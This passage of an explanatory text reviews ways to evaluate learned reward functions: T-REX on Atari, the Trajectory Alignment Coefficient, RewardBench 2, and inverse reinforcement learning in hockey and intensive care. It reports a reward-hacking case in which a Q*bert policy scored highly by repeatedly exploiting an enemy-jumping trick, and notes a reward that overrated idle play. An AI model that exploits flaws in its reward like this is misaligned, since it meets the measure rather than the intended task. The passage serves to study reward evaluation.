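Scoring recorded trajectories is a more direct test. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked demonstrations, in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. For most of the Atari games, they recorded 12 playthroughs by a program at successive stages of its training, hid the score and the number of lives, and trained a neural network to give higher returns to the better playthroughs. They then plotted predicted returns against true scores for a set of playthroughs that included some much better than any the network had learned from.

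| Game | Best demonstration | Policy trained on inferred reward | Predicted returns match true scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | Well |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | Well |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | Well |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | Less well |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | Less well |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Less well |

The predictions were also accurate for Beam Rider and Space Invaders. These plots test what the rollout method misses, and the two tests give different results on Q*bert. The reward predicted the quality of a Q*bert game poorly, but the policy trained on it scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. It did so by repeatedly making an enemy jump off the edge of the board, a trick that none of the demonstrations contained. In Pong, the reward was higher for long, close games.

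A good match between predicted and true returns is reassuring only for the kinds of play in the plot. Ranked games from a steadily improving program don't include an idle player, which a later reward for Beam Rider overrated. Brown and colleagues also rescaled the predicted returns to the same range as the true ones, so the plots can't show whether the reward predicts the absolute size of the gaps between returns correctly.

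Brown and colleagues asked people on Mechanical Turk to judge pairs of recorded games. The majority verdicts agreed with the true scores, which came from the games themselves, in only 63 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game. A perfect reward would have agreed with those verdicts no more often than that. An evaluator who has only human labels therefore needs to estimate how often they are wrong before deciding that 80 per cent agreement makes a reward poor.

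### Agreement with a person's ranking

Outside games and simulations, a person's ranking is often the best standard available. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to measure how closely a reward reproduces it. The evaluator asks the person to compare pairs of trajectories, or lotteries over trajectories, and then orders the same pairs by expected return. The coefficient is

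(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs in the same order, Q the number in opposite orders, X the number tied only under the reward, and Y the number tied only for the person. It runs from −1 to 1.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate it with a self-driving car whose reward gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A lottery with a 90 per cent chance of a safe drive and a 10 per cent chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would probably disagree. If a person reverses that pair but agrees with the reward on the other five, the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Without the lottery, the coefficient would be 1, even though the reward ranks driving above staying parked whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six.

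The third estimate in the commuter's table also gets a perfect 1 if the evaluator compares only complete routes. Adding the coin toss between A and B lowers the coefficient to 0.67, because the estimate ranks C above the toss when the toss is better by a minute. The choice of pairs matters as much as it did for coverage distributions. Every pair also counts equally, so misranking two options that differ by a few seconds lowers the coefficient as much as misranking two that differ by an hour.

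Scaling never changes the coefficient. Shaping doesn't change it either, provided the options being compared have the same distribution of starting states. The choice of discount factor can change it, since the evaluator needs one to calculate the returns.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who work with reinforcement learning. The participants chose between reward functions for a task in which practitioners are known to struggle with reward design. Seeing the coefficient raised their rate of choosing rewards that led to good policies by 41 per cent and reduced their reported mental effort by a factor of 1.5. About 82 per cent preferred having it to seeing only the reward functions. The study supports the coefficient as a design aid, but its measure of success was again the trained policy, and the sample was small.

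*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, a follow-up from 2026, extends the coefficient's use from adjusting rewards to learning them. Testing a learned reward requires fresh comparisons, because the reward will usually agree with the preferences it was fitted to. A reliable test also needs many comparisons. If a reward orders 90 of 100 independent pairs correctly, the 95 per cent interval for its accuracy runs from about 83 to 94 per cent. Pairs that share trajectories are not independent, so the 66 pairs that can be formed from 12 recorded games contain much less information than 66 pairs of separate games.

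### Choosing between language-model answers

Developers test reward models by having them score answers to the same prompt, one of which is known to be better. In RewardBench 2, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues released in 2025, most items have one good answer and three bad ones. The reward model passes an item if it scores the good answer highest, which guessing would achieve a quarter of the time. Reward models scored about 20 percentage points lower on average than on the first RewardBench, partly because the new prompts came from people rather than existing benchmarks.

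Four answers form six pairs, and this test covers only the three that include the good answer. A reward model can therefore pass every item while ranking the three bad answers in the wrong order. This matters little to someone who wants the best answer, but a developer comparing two weak language models needs a test that also compares bad answers with each other.

Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores correlated strongly with the results of best-of-n sampling, which is unsurprising because both involve picking the best of several answers to one prompt. The scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning less reliably. A reward model with a high score could still give poor results if it and the language model being trained started from different models.

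A reward model can also rank every pair correctly and still not be useful for training. Razin and colleagues proved in 2025 that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if it gives the language model's typical answers nearly equal scores. For example, dividing every score by 1,000 leaves the order of all answers unchanged but shrinks a gap of 1 to 0.001. If the penalty strength β is 0.1, the best policy under the penalised objective raises the odds of the better answer over the worse one by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, before the change, but by only about 1 per cent afterwards. The success or failure of a training run is therefore weak evidence of how well a reward model ranks answers.

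### When nobody knows the true reward

In sport and medicine, researchers have inferred rewards from people's behaviour and then used those rewards to judge the same people. Luo, Schulte and Poupart did this in 2020 with 4.5 million events from the National Hockey League. Because goals are too rare to show the value of most actions, the researchers treated professional play as expert demonstrations, inferred a reward from it, and combined that reward with the goals. They then ranked players by the value of their actions.

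The reported evidence for the player ranking is that it correlates highly with standard measures of success and gives consistent results over a season. Both make the ranking plausible. But a ranking that copied the standard measures would correlate with them perfectly and add nothing. The new ranking is useful only where it disagrees with the standard measures, and the correlation can't show which is right in those cases. Consistency can't show this either, because a ranking that always overrates the same type of player is also consistent. A more direct test would be whether teams do better than expected after signing players whom only the new ranking rates highly.

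Bovenzi and colleagues applied IRL to intensive care in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*. They inferred a reward from clinicians' decisions, removed the treatment records that departed most from the consensus, and inferred the reward again from the rest. They aimed to identify suboptimal decisions by comparing clinicians with their peers. They found that the benefit of removing those decisions varied by disease and demographic group.

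The reward is inferred from the same consensus that is used to judge decisions. An unusual decision will look bad whether the clinician made a mistake or noticed something that the records omit, and a mistake that most clinicians make will look good. Patients' outcomes could be an independent check. But sicker patients tend to get unusual treatment and to do worse whatever the treatment, so the evaluator would have to compare patients who were equally ill when the decision was made.

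Some checks don't require knowing the true reward. Brown and colleagues, in their work on automatically ranked demonstrations, train a policy to copy a demonstrator and then add more and more random actions to it, assuming that more noise makes the behaviour worse. They use the resulting order to learn a reward, but an evaluator could also use it to test a reward learned from other data. A reward that ranks the noisier versions higher is almost certainly wrong. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the reward is right, because the noise may never produce the two options that someone needs to compare.

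The confidence intervals of van der Laan and colleagues also need no true reward, but they can't be used to test the behavioural model they assume. Predicting choices in a changed environment tests more of the assumptions. For example, an analyst could record a prediction before route A closes for a week, saying whether the commuter will mostly take B or C, and then check it against the commuter's choices. This test still can't rule out the anti-rational commuter, who would switch to the same route.
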